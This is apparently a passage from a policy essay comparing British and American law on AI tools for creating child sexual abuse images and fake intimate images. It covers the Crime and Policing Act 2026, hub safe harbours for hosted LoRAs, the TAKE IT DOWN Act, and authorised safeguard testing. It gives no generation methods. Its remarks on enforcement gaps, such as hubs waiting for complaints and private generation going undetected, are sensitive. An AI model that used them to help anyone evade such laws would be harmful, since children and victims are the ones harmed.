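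Britain's approach is narrower. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program, file or service designed for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A separate section, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making and supplying tools for fake intimate images. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the section 72 offence won't criminalise AI developers and is meant for offenders who optimise models for abuse. The offence would therefore apply to someone who trains or sells a LoRA designed to create child sexual abuse images, but it wouldn't press developers to tune the base model.

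The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) said the Act would take effect on 29 June 2026. But according to the official text, section 72 wasn't in force when the Act became law on 29 April, and the online copy of Part 5 still marks the section as prospective, so prosecutors probably can't use it yet.

Section 72 protects a hub that stores an abusive model without knowing what it is, as long as the hub removes the file promptly once it knows. That is fair to a hub with millions of files, but it gives the hub little reason to screen its LoRAs, because it would have to act on any harmful ones it found, and it keeps its protection if it waits for complaints.

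American federal law focuses on images and the acts of making and publishing them. Generating CSAM is illegal whatever the purpose (WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim can't use that procedure to make a hub delete a LoRA, because a LoRA is not an image. Transformer reported in July 2025 that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images. The UK has since legislated, but Congress doesn't appear to have done so.

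Laws against acts apply equally to open and closed models, and to tools nobody has thought of yet. But someone has to discover the act, which is difficult when a person makes pictures at home and shows them to nobody. Laws against tools work earlier, when a seller advertises a tool or a hub lists it, so they mostly affect the supply to people who wouldn't build their own.

Criminal liability for generating CSAM stops developers from testing whether their safeguards against it work, as the British government acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The Act therefore lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to hold abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing, and the government says the new rules will also allow checks for NCII and extreme pornography. Authorised testers could check a developer's figures for AI CSAM directly, instead of inferring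 them from pictures of children wearing glasses.
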